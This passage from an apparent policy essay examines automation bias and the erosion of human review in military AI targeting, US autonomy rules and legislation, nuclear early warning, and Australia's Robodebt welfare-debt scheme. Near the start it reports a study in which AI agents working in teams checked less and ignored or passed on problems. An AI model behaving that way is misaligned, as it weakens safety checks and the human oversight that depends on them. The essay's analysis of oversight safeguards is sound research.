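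Richard and colleagues' paper is a conceptual analysis based on 26 documents about military testing and roughly a dozen interviews. They acknowledge that most of the relevant research predates the use of agents and that nobody has tested their conclusions in a command setting. The closest experimental evidence is civilian. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks could behave less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent checked less and was more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

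In that study, putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but having the agents criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. Military staffs assign responsibility for similar reasons, so the same approach could plausibly help them too. But an agent in charge of safety is still software and may miss the same problems as the other agents, so its approval shouldn't count as an examination by a person.

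### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The largest relevant experiment on automation bias used members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

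If the same pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could do harm by moving officers from mild distrust to overconfidence. This is an inference, because the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone. Its participants also had no career at stake and no superior waiting for an answer. Officers might check more carefully because lives depend on the result, or less carefully because they are tired and have seen the system be right many times.

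*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether holding people accountable reduces their errors when they monitor a simulated system with an automated aid. The researchers counted two kinds of error: missing a problem that the aid had failed to report, and following the aid when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

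The same researchers had less success with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this correlation afterwards, so it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. The study still suggests that an extra warning on the approval screen, or an extra signature, will do little for people who already know they are responsible.

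What people are held accountable for probably matters more than whether they are held accountable at all. An Israeli officer whose superiors counted targets was, in a sense, accountable for output. The experiment with the automated aid gives reason to expect benefits when superiors examine accuracy, but they can do that only if somebody later finds out which targets were wrong.

Adding a second person may not help much either, as in the invented example of four reviewers who make the same errors. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems the automation did not report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about the bias reduced only the second kind of error.

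Showing reasons beside a recommendation is not a dependable safeguard. In the second DASH experiment, the reasons gave battle managers more confidence in the software. Research reviewed by Richard and colleagues indicates that explanations sometimes increase overreliance, particularly when they take effort to read or merely make the answer sound more plausible. The same review notes that people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, which leaves them less prepared when it fails.

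The table illustrates how this complicates the 97% result by comparing a tool whose plans are 70% valid with one whose plans are 97% valid. The rates at which staff catch the invalid plans are invented.

| Tool and staff | Bad plans proposed, of 100 | Share caught | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% valid, close checking | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| 97% valid, close checking | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| 97% valid, little checking | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |

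When staff check plans closely, they approve 90 percent fewer bad ones with the better tool. If they check less carefully because the tool is so often right, most of that benefit disappears. If the army also dismisses half the reviewers, the rest of the benefit may disappear too. The better tool would still save time, which may justify using it, but its accuracy alone does not justify removing reviewers.

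Experiments with serving personnel in 2025 and 2026 could have measured these catch rates. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork during the second DASH experiment. But the published accounts of DASH and MASH do not report how often operators accepted recommendations that would have failed, so they cannot show whether military training protects against automation bias.

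### The case for a smaller staff

The argument for smaller staffs also draws on air campaign planning, so it does not depend on the 20-to-2,000 figure. American planners prepare each day's air strikes over a 72-hour cycle and lock the target list 36 hours before the strikes. Adding a target later may mean moving aircraft, tankers and crews throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could reduce the scheduling stage, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, to a few hours, including human review. That software does not yet exist, though delivery companies already solve similar scheduling problems.

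A shorter cycle could protect civilians as well as speed up attacks. A check made an hour before a strike is more likely to reflect how a building is being used than one made two days before. Software that can rebuild the strike schedule in minutes would also make it easier to withdraw a doubtful target without disrupting the other strikes. Copying errors should also fall if fewer people retype data.

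Large headquarters are also easier to find and destroy. Two thousand people need many vehicles, generators and radios, which drones and satellites can detect, while 20 people could work from a few vehicles and move often. This is a strong reason to move people out of the command post but a weaker reason to abolish their jobs, because some reviewers could work hundreds of miles away as long as communications hold. If communications fail, a small staff may lose both its reviewers and its software, and will have too few people to do the work by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this loss of resilience among the risks, along with pressure from leaders to cut so many people and so much time that the staff can't properly make the judgements still left to it.

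A staff can use the time that software saves to plan more strikes or to examine targets more carefully. Suppose planning 100 strikes takes a staff 100 hours, of which 20 go to examining the targets, and software cuts the other 80 hours to eight. The staff could still work 100 hours and spend 92 of them on examination, which would allow about 55 minutes per target instead of 12. It could also plan about 357 strikes in those 100 hours, with 12 minutes of examination per target, or dismiss most of its people. An experiment that measured only speed would make all three look like successes.

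### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments compared a large staff with a small one using the same software on the same problems. An army needs that comparison before it cuts posts. The experiment should include targets that are wrong in ways the software cannot detect from its own data, such as a clinic listed as a depot, and should give some reviewers separate evidence. Otherwise it would test how well people follow the software's reasoning but not whether they catch errors in its data.

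A good tool is hard to test in this way because it rarely fails. At an error rate of 3%, researchers would need about 3,300 plans to see 100 bad ones. They could plant extra errors, but participants who see frequent mistakes will start looking for them. A realistic trial would have to keep errors rare and last for weeks, with reviewers doing their ordinary jobs. DASH simulations last about an hour each, during two-week events, which is too short to show what happens once approval has become routine.

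An enemy can also feed false information to sensors or learn which patterns the software looks for. The published DASH results do not separate this risk from that of ordinary errors.

The Air Force is moving towards harder problems. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later DASH experiment, Ohlund describes giving operators ambiguous situations in which they must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to a commander's real work but harder to mark. A percentage of valid plans will mean little unless the Air Force publishes who marked them and how often the markers disagreed.

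## Military rules meant to keep human judgement in the chain

An army that adopts good planning software can still lose the human checks around it, so it matters what its rules require people to do. The main American rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to allow for human judgement. It does not require anyone to spend a minimum time on a target or to look at separate evidence, and it largely excludes software that only recommends targets.

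### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

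The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, points out that the 2023 revision again did not explain that phrase. CNAS (2023), a defence think tank, notes that the wording has been central to the American position in UN talks, and that changing it would have been very significant. One reason to keep the standard flexible is that a crew facing a ballistic missile can't deliberate as long as a planner who has a month. But without an explanation of the phrase, an inspector has no benchmark for judging whether an officer exercised enough judgement.

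The requirement also applies mainly to design. A system could satisfy it by displaying all the evidence beside a large "reject" button, even if the officer using it spent 20 seconds on each name and approved them all. The directive separately requires people who use these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, but again sets no minimum.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials' checks include whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon and whether it will stop or ask an operator if it can't keep an engagement within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they also check for realistic testing and adequate training. A substantial change to the algorithm or the intended targets requires a new review. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defence can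 waive the process.

These reviews resemble the long examination of ACAS X before airlines could use it. Several officials examine a weapon before it is used in combat, where the chain of command may be very short. But they assess the weapon's design and planned use, not each strike, so they cannot replace an analyst who would have noticed that a particular building was a school.

The senior reviews do not apply to weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects such as missiles. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exception. The directive's other requirements would still apply, including the requirement that the controls make clear "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, the tactical director who ordered the launchers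 to "ready" apparently lacked that information.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A weapon that suggests potential targets to its operator can fall within the rules as a semi-autonomous weapon. But the rules apparently don't cover a planning system such as Maven when it sends the same suggestion to an office, where someone later assigns a missile to the target.

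Rosen and Anderson-Samways reach the same conclusion in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They attribute the gap to a presumption that such software preserves human judgement because it only shapes the use of force rather than carrying it out. In their view, the software structures the decision before a human takes part. The Israeli officer who called himself "a stamp of approval" was also formally making a decision.

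Treating Maven as a semi-autonomous weapon would not subject it to the senior reviews, but it would require the Pentagon to test the software realistically and teach its users what it can't do. That might have helped before the Minab strike, when some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

The directive may soon change. President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). At the time, he was also directing the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions, on which nobody can agree. A clearer definition of an autonomous weapon would be useful,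 but the new directive would still not cover Maven unless it also applied to software that makes recommendations.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth set out different priorities in an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy calls for the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is to develop AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", in which an AI system does something its users don't intend.

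The strategy calls for monthly figures on how quickly projects deploy AI and how fast operations run. It also ties future funding mainly to how much people use a system and to its "mission impact". That impact could include bad recommendations that a reviewer caught, but the strategy doesn't call for a count of them. An American staff under pressure to show high use and short cycle times would have reason not to spend long on a doubtful file, like the Israeli staff whose superiors counted targets.

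The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

Hegseth also wants suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but 30 days leaves little time to discover its rare errors. A reviewer who has learned that one model confuses warehouses with barracks may also have to learn its replacement's errors from scratch. As a compromise, the military could release each model quickly for summarising documents but keep it out of target selection until it passes a longer trial.

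The strategy also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Liang describes the coercive measures the Pentagon then took against the company. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for public rules because the Pentagon can look for another supplier. A safeguard against fully autonomous weapons would also not stop the Pentagon from using a model to propose targets that people approve in seconds.

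### Congress and the September hearing

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the bill would also ban the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The ban repeats the directive's unclear phrase, but the bill would more specifically require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets.

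The Pentagon's testing office would have to establish that the systems work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that this year's budget request cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds, so it could have more work and fewer staff. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a negotiated text on 8 December, so the final law may differ from the June draft.

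Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, is more useful against command compression because its design requirements cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand. The bill would also create a civilian-harm office, which could restore some of the work the Pentagon had cut before Minab. But many of the design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The certification required before fielding covers only weapons that select and engage targets without supervision, so a targeting staff could keep using uncertified recommendation software.

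On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reports their concern about speed in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs 15 minutes to authenticate each one, five officers can clear only 20 an hour, leaving 320 targets waiting after eight hours. The commander can then hold those targets back, find ten more officers, or tell the existing five to hurry, which looks the same on paper as proper authentication.

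A rule that secured more time for each target would also have to secure access to evidence beyond the machine's summary.

### Nuclear weapons

The strictest rule covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Their statement is not a treaty and contains no means of verification. In its defence law for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

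The Senate committee's 2026 draft is firmer. Liang reports that it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties sought in 2023. The draft would not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

None of these texts settles how far a president may rely on a machine's warning or advice. A president could personally order a launch, as the rule requires, after software had detected the supposed attack, estimated the losses and ranked the possible replies. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Biden administration policy document, went further by promising to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision, but it doesn't specify what evidence that person should see.

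In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a second source, ground radar, had detected nothing. American early warning also uses both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which later track the missiles.

An alarm from two sensors is stronger evidence of an attack when the sources are kept separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that satellites give one false alarm every five years, that a real attack would come once in 500 years, and that both satellites and radar would detect it. There would be 100 false satellite alarms for each real one. If radar independently confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, a false alarm on both sensors would occur once in 5,000 years, so a double alarm would probably be real. But if software combined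 the two feeds and, through a fault, reported a confirmation for one false alarm in ten, false "confirmed" alarms would occur once every 50 years and outnumber real attacks by ten to one.

A stricter nuclear rule could require officers to see the satellite and radar results separately, with a label on anything that software had inferred. But a president may have only minutes, and sorting through raw data takes time. Software that recognised a real launch sooner would give people more time to check the warning. That is a good reason to use AI in early warning, as long as commanders don't respond by launching their own missiles sooner.

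### Designs that could restore a lost step

Ordinary targeting needs more detailed rules because staffs handle so many proposals. Several designs would each restore part of what a human staff once did. The table shows the estimated work for 1,000 targets, based on invented assumptions.

| Design | What it would restore | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer with separate evidence | An independent look at the target | 333 hours, at 20 minutes each |
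| Limit of six approvals an hour per officer | Time for the approver to examine the file | 167 hours |
| Refresh of old intelligence | A check on whether the place has changed | 200 hours, if 400 files are out of date and each takes half an hour |
| Machine search for reasons to reject | Someone to raise an objection | 27 hours, if staff spend half an hour on each of 54 flags |
| Record of the evidence each approver saw | A way to detect nominal steps | 50 hours, if auditors spend an hour on one approval in 20 |
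| Named accountable officer | A person who must answer for the strike | Depends on how closely the officer checks |

The first five would together take 777 hours of work, which 13 people working 12 hours a day could finish in five days. That is a modest burden for an attacker who chooses when the war starts, but it would be a serious one during fast-moving fighting, when targets keep changing.

A second reviewer is most useful when he doesn't know the first reviewer's conclusion. The army could give him only the coordinates and ask what is there. He would look at a recent image and a public map, write down his answer, and only then see the machine's label. A disagreement would put the target on hold until somebody resolved it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage. But the repeated reviews of the Minab file suggest that this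 will do little unless some of the reviewers have other evidence.

Two-person crews did poorly in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which is evidence against simply adding a colleague. But both crew members watched the same aircraft systems, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer with separate evidence would do better. The main difficulty in providing separate evidence is that some targets rest on a single secret source, such as an intercepted call. For those targets, a rule could require a more senior officer's approval and a clear statement that nobody has confirmed the source.

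Software would enforce an hourly limit by refusing further approvals from an officer who had reached it. A commander who wanted more strikes would have to add reviewers. Six approvals an hour would leave ten minutes for each, 30 times as long as the 20-second check reported in Gaza. But an officer could still glance at a file for 20 seconds and spend the rest of the time on something else, so the limit needs to be combined with access to evidence and some later audit. The published accounts of the DASH planning experiments don't report a test of such a limit. The Patriot case is a warning from real operations, because the Air Force's permission rule effectively took the batteries out of combat.

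To prevent strikes based on old intelligence, the software could refuse to forward a target once its file had expired, perhaps after a few days for a vehicle depot and several months for a bridge. At Minab, officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old files, so locking the file would probably work better than adding another warning. Staff could still defeat the rule by renewing the date without checking the site. To prevent this, the renewal form could require a detail found only in a recent image, such as what stands at the entrance. But satellites and analysts are scarce, and cloud may hide a site for days, so if every file expires, commanders will start granting blanket exceptions.

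Software can also help by looking for reasons not to strike. A separate program would search for signs that a site was a school, a clinic or a home. It could put a target on hold, but never approve it or raise its score. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are schools. A program that catches four of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other targets will produce about 54 flags. Spending half an hour reviewing each flag seems well worth it to save four schools. The checks for inconsistencies added to Maven after Minab are a partial version of this.

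The fifth school is the difficult case, because staff may treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is safe to strike. An enemy could also trigger a false flag by listing a command post as a clinic on a public map. Both problems are reasons to have a person investigate, not to let the program overrule its own flag. The search should also use different data from the software that proposes targets, because a mistaken entry in a shared database could mislead both.

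Records let an investigator tell whether an approver checked a recommendation or only signed it, though they do not prevent a bad strike. Kelly's bill would require records of target data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions. For command compression, the most useful entries would be which documents an approver opened and how long each stayed on screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also ask for the system's written reasoning in a form people can read, and specify that it should be "faithful", because a fluent explanation may not reflect what produced the recommendation.

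Auditing even one approval in 20 could expose a serious problem quickly. If an officer approved 10% of targets without opening any evidence, a random check of 30 of his approvals would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Officers who know they may be audited may open documents without reading them, so auditors would have to ask some of them what a document showed.

Making a named officer accountable could give that officer a reason to insist on all these checks. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate an accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. Australian military doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, already treats accountability as an element of command. Naming an officer is easy, but it may make some officers so cautious that they miss legitimate targets. A greater danger is that the army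 chooses a junior officer with no power over the timetable, creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

The experiments on accountability only partly support this design, since telling airline pilots that they were accountable made little difference. Naming an officer will probably help most if the officer can refuse a target, can demand more time and knows that someone will check whether approved targets were correct. This suggests naming a commander who controls the pace rather than the last person to click.

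Personal accountability can also conflict with honest reporting. Kelly's bill would create a central repository for failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting, and let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The repository would include cases in which AI selected the wrong target and a person stopped it. These cases show how often the human check works, but a reviewer may not report a near miss if reporting it could end a colleague's career. Aviation partly avoids this problem by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. The armed forces could do the same, while leaving prosecutors free to gather their own evidence of recklessness.

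People also need enough skill to use a check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to a system may erode an operator's ability to assess a complex case alone. The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills. Kelly's regular tests in manual identification would give better evidence, as long as they included cases where the software was wrong.

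### If the enemy does not slow down

All these designs face the objection that an enemy may not wait. Hegseth's strategy treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and speed clearly does win some engagements. A unit under artillery fire cannot wait for a second analyst to describe the enemy gun's surroundings. An enemy who knew about an hourly limit could also expose many targets at once, hoping that most would escape before officers approved strikes on them.

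The objection is much weaker for fixed targets. If 700 of 1,000 targets are buildings, a staff can check those before the war and keep its reviewers for the 300 that move. Updating the buildings' files on the last day would still take work, but less than starting from nothing. A faster strike also doesn't always help the attacker. The two Tomahawks that hit the school and its grounds at Minab could have been used against a military target.

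Exceptions for troops in danger are therefore reasonable, but they need limits. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also believed it was acting in self-defence. An army could let officers skip a check in an emergency, require them to record why, and count the exceptions each week. If most strikes were soon recorded as emergencies, a senior commander would know the rule had stopped working.

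### The UN decision of November 2026

International rules may take longer. According to The Science Diplomat, governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

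The decision concerns autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether it covers systems such as Lavender and Maven. Under the American definition, a weapon is not autonomous if a person selects each target, even if that person looks only briefly. The negotiators could close part of this gap by requiring that whoever approves an attack has enough time and evidence to reach a different conclusion from the machine's. If they settle for a phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment", each government will decide for itself whether 20 seconds of review is enough.

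## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, often before any official had examined their cases. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their pay over a longer period. The law did not allow this method, and government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began.

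The evidence for this case is much better than for any of the military cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry that could compel evidence. It heard 115 witnesses, and the government gave it more than 958,000 documents in response to its notices, according to Austaxpolicy's *Robodebt royal commission releases final report*.

### What a compliance officer used to do

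Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help at once. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency within the Department of Human Services. Employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single annual figure. The department compared the two sets of records and found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies a year.

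The department once treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. The inquiry's overview, reproduced in the legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the old procedure. Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

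Officials were already averaging income before Robodebt made it the default. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes officers dividing annual pay into 26 fortnights by hand, before a previous government automated the work on a small scale in 2011. But the Royal Commission found that officials had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched their real income.

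### How averaging produced a debt

Under the new process, the department sent the recipient the employer's figure and asked them to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient supplied payslips, the department used the ones it accepted. If the recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given. It then calculated a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

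Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. (All these figures are invented.)

| Each fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
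| Earnings assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not claimed | $200 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $400 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayments add up to $5,200, and the scheme's 10% penalty would bring the demand to $5,720. If she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned $26,000 that year, she gets the same debt.

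Averaging can also understate a debt. If she had instead claimed $600 a fortnight while working and hidden her earnings, she would owe $7,800, but averaging would again give $5,200. The method is accurate for someone with steady pay, but many welfare recipients have casual or intermittent jobs, so the department was using it on people whose debts it was especially likely to get wrong.

### The missing official

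The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. The department's officers had once reviewed 20,000 files a year, and at that rate the planned reviews would have taken about 43 years. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

The expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The department estimated gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. If that estimate had been right, a review by an officer costing $300 (an invented figure) would have saved much more than it cost. But the estimate was far too high, partly because the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. Automation therefore made it seem worthwhile to pursue people whose cases had not justified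 an officer's time.

The burden of proof moved to recipients, many of whom could not supply the independent evidence that officers had once collected. The department asked about jobs from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked.

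In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Robodebt treated a failure to respond as support for the machine's figure, much as the Patriot software had counted the Tornado's missing radio reply against it. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that, at full scale, 60% of reviews would probably lead to inaccurate debts. That would have been about 520,000 reviews. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

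Staff who saw mistakes had little power to correct them. A Centrelink whistleblower reported in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence recipients had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims, even though it had recognised the need for a manual check. Computers also generated most of the notices that ordered banks and the tax office to hand over people's money.

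Robodebt is the clearest example so far of a removed step, because in many cases no official examined the proposed debt. The online system was only part of the cause. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but, as a rule, still relied on the tax data when nobody replied, which made their check largely a formality even before the software removed it.

### Five years of legal advice

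In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, were among those who gave the government repeated chances to stop.

| Date | Advice on averaging | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers doubted that it was consistent with the law | Told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change, then left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
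| Early 2017 | A Social Services lawyer accepted it "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | Used the advice to defend the scheme |
| August 2018 | A private law firm's draft concluded that the law did not permit it | Never had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for one woman's debt | Chose to recalculate her debt, and sought a further opinion |
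| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that an average alone could not prove a debt | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals also set aside debts based on averaging. The Department of Human Services followed their directions in each case but otherwise ignored the decisions. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

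The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, should have provided an independent review. In April 2017 he concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report whenever anyone challenged them. But he had relied heavily on information from the two departments he was investigating. The Royal Commission found that they had deceived his office, including by falsely claiming that Human Services had changed the process to address the 2014 legal concerns.

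### The people who chose the scheme

Averaging a $26,000 income over 26 fortnights requires no artificial intelligence. People decided to treat the result as proof, to apply it to past years and to presume a debt when a recipient did not reply. Officials in Human Services proposed the scheme when the government wanted savings and Scott Morrison, the social services minister, was promising to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In February 2015 Morrison signed a document that recorded the need for legislative change and authorised officials to develop the proposal. By early March they had drafted a version for Cabinet in which they did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

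At least one official hid the problem deliberately, which goes beyond March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It also blamed a rushed timetable, his department's failure to involve its lawyers properly and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law".

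Ministers also had a chance to reconsider once complaints began. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister in 2017, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. The Commission also knew of people who had died by suicide after the government raised debts against them, and found that these deaths did not prompt either department to review the wider problem.

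### From caseworkers to system designers

Robodebt resembles a change that Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They wrote that frontline officials in large public agencies once had ample discretion in dealing with individual clients. In some agencies, information technology had since eliminated those officials' jobs, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors.

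A caseworker who sees a gap in someone's earnings can decide to telephone the employer. In an automated system, a designer decides once, for everybody, how the system will handle such gaps and what will happen if a person doesn't answer. Someone still exercises discretion, but does so before any case arises and without meeting the people affected.

This change has advantages. Caseworkers make different mistakes and may treat similar people differently, and an auditor would have to read thousands of files to find out. A lawyer can examine a single written rule in a day, and correcting it fixes every later case. But if nobody corrects a flawed rule, the same mistake recurs in every case of the same kind. Employing more people to apply the rule would not help unless they could depart from it.

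The Australian lawyers examined the rule and found the fault before the scheme started. Bovens and Zouridis's account explains how the caseworkers lost their discretion, but not why the lawyers' advice failed to stop the scheme. Senior officials and ministers, not programmers, made the most important choices. Any check on a system like this has to apply to the people who approve its rules, and come from someone they cannot mislead or ignore.

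### Refunds and compensation

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before it settled a test case brought by Deanna Amato. In that case the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000.

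A class action brought further payments. Group members received about $112 million in 2022 under the first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers appealed that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission reported, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved another $475 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this amount, an average of $3,800 each. Payments should start by the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

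### Two findings of corruption and no prosecutions

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

In March 2026 it found that two of the six, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared three other officials and Morrison, who had later become prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

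The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he had failed to ask why a proposal that needed new legislation in February no longer needed it in March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and that ministers had to rely on departments to complete the legal checklist accurately. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

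The volume of work is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it also suggests that Cabinet's approval was close to nominal. Although the ministers formally had authority over the scheme, the officials who filled in the checklist held much of it in practice.

Robodebt also shows the problem of many hands, because lawyers, managers, secretaries and ministers each controlled part of the decision. Justice Murphy, who ruled on the first settlement in 2021, thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. As with Minab, it was easier to show that the government had broken the law than to prove what any one person knew.

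### New rules for automated decisions

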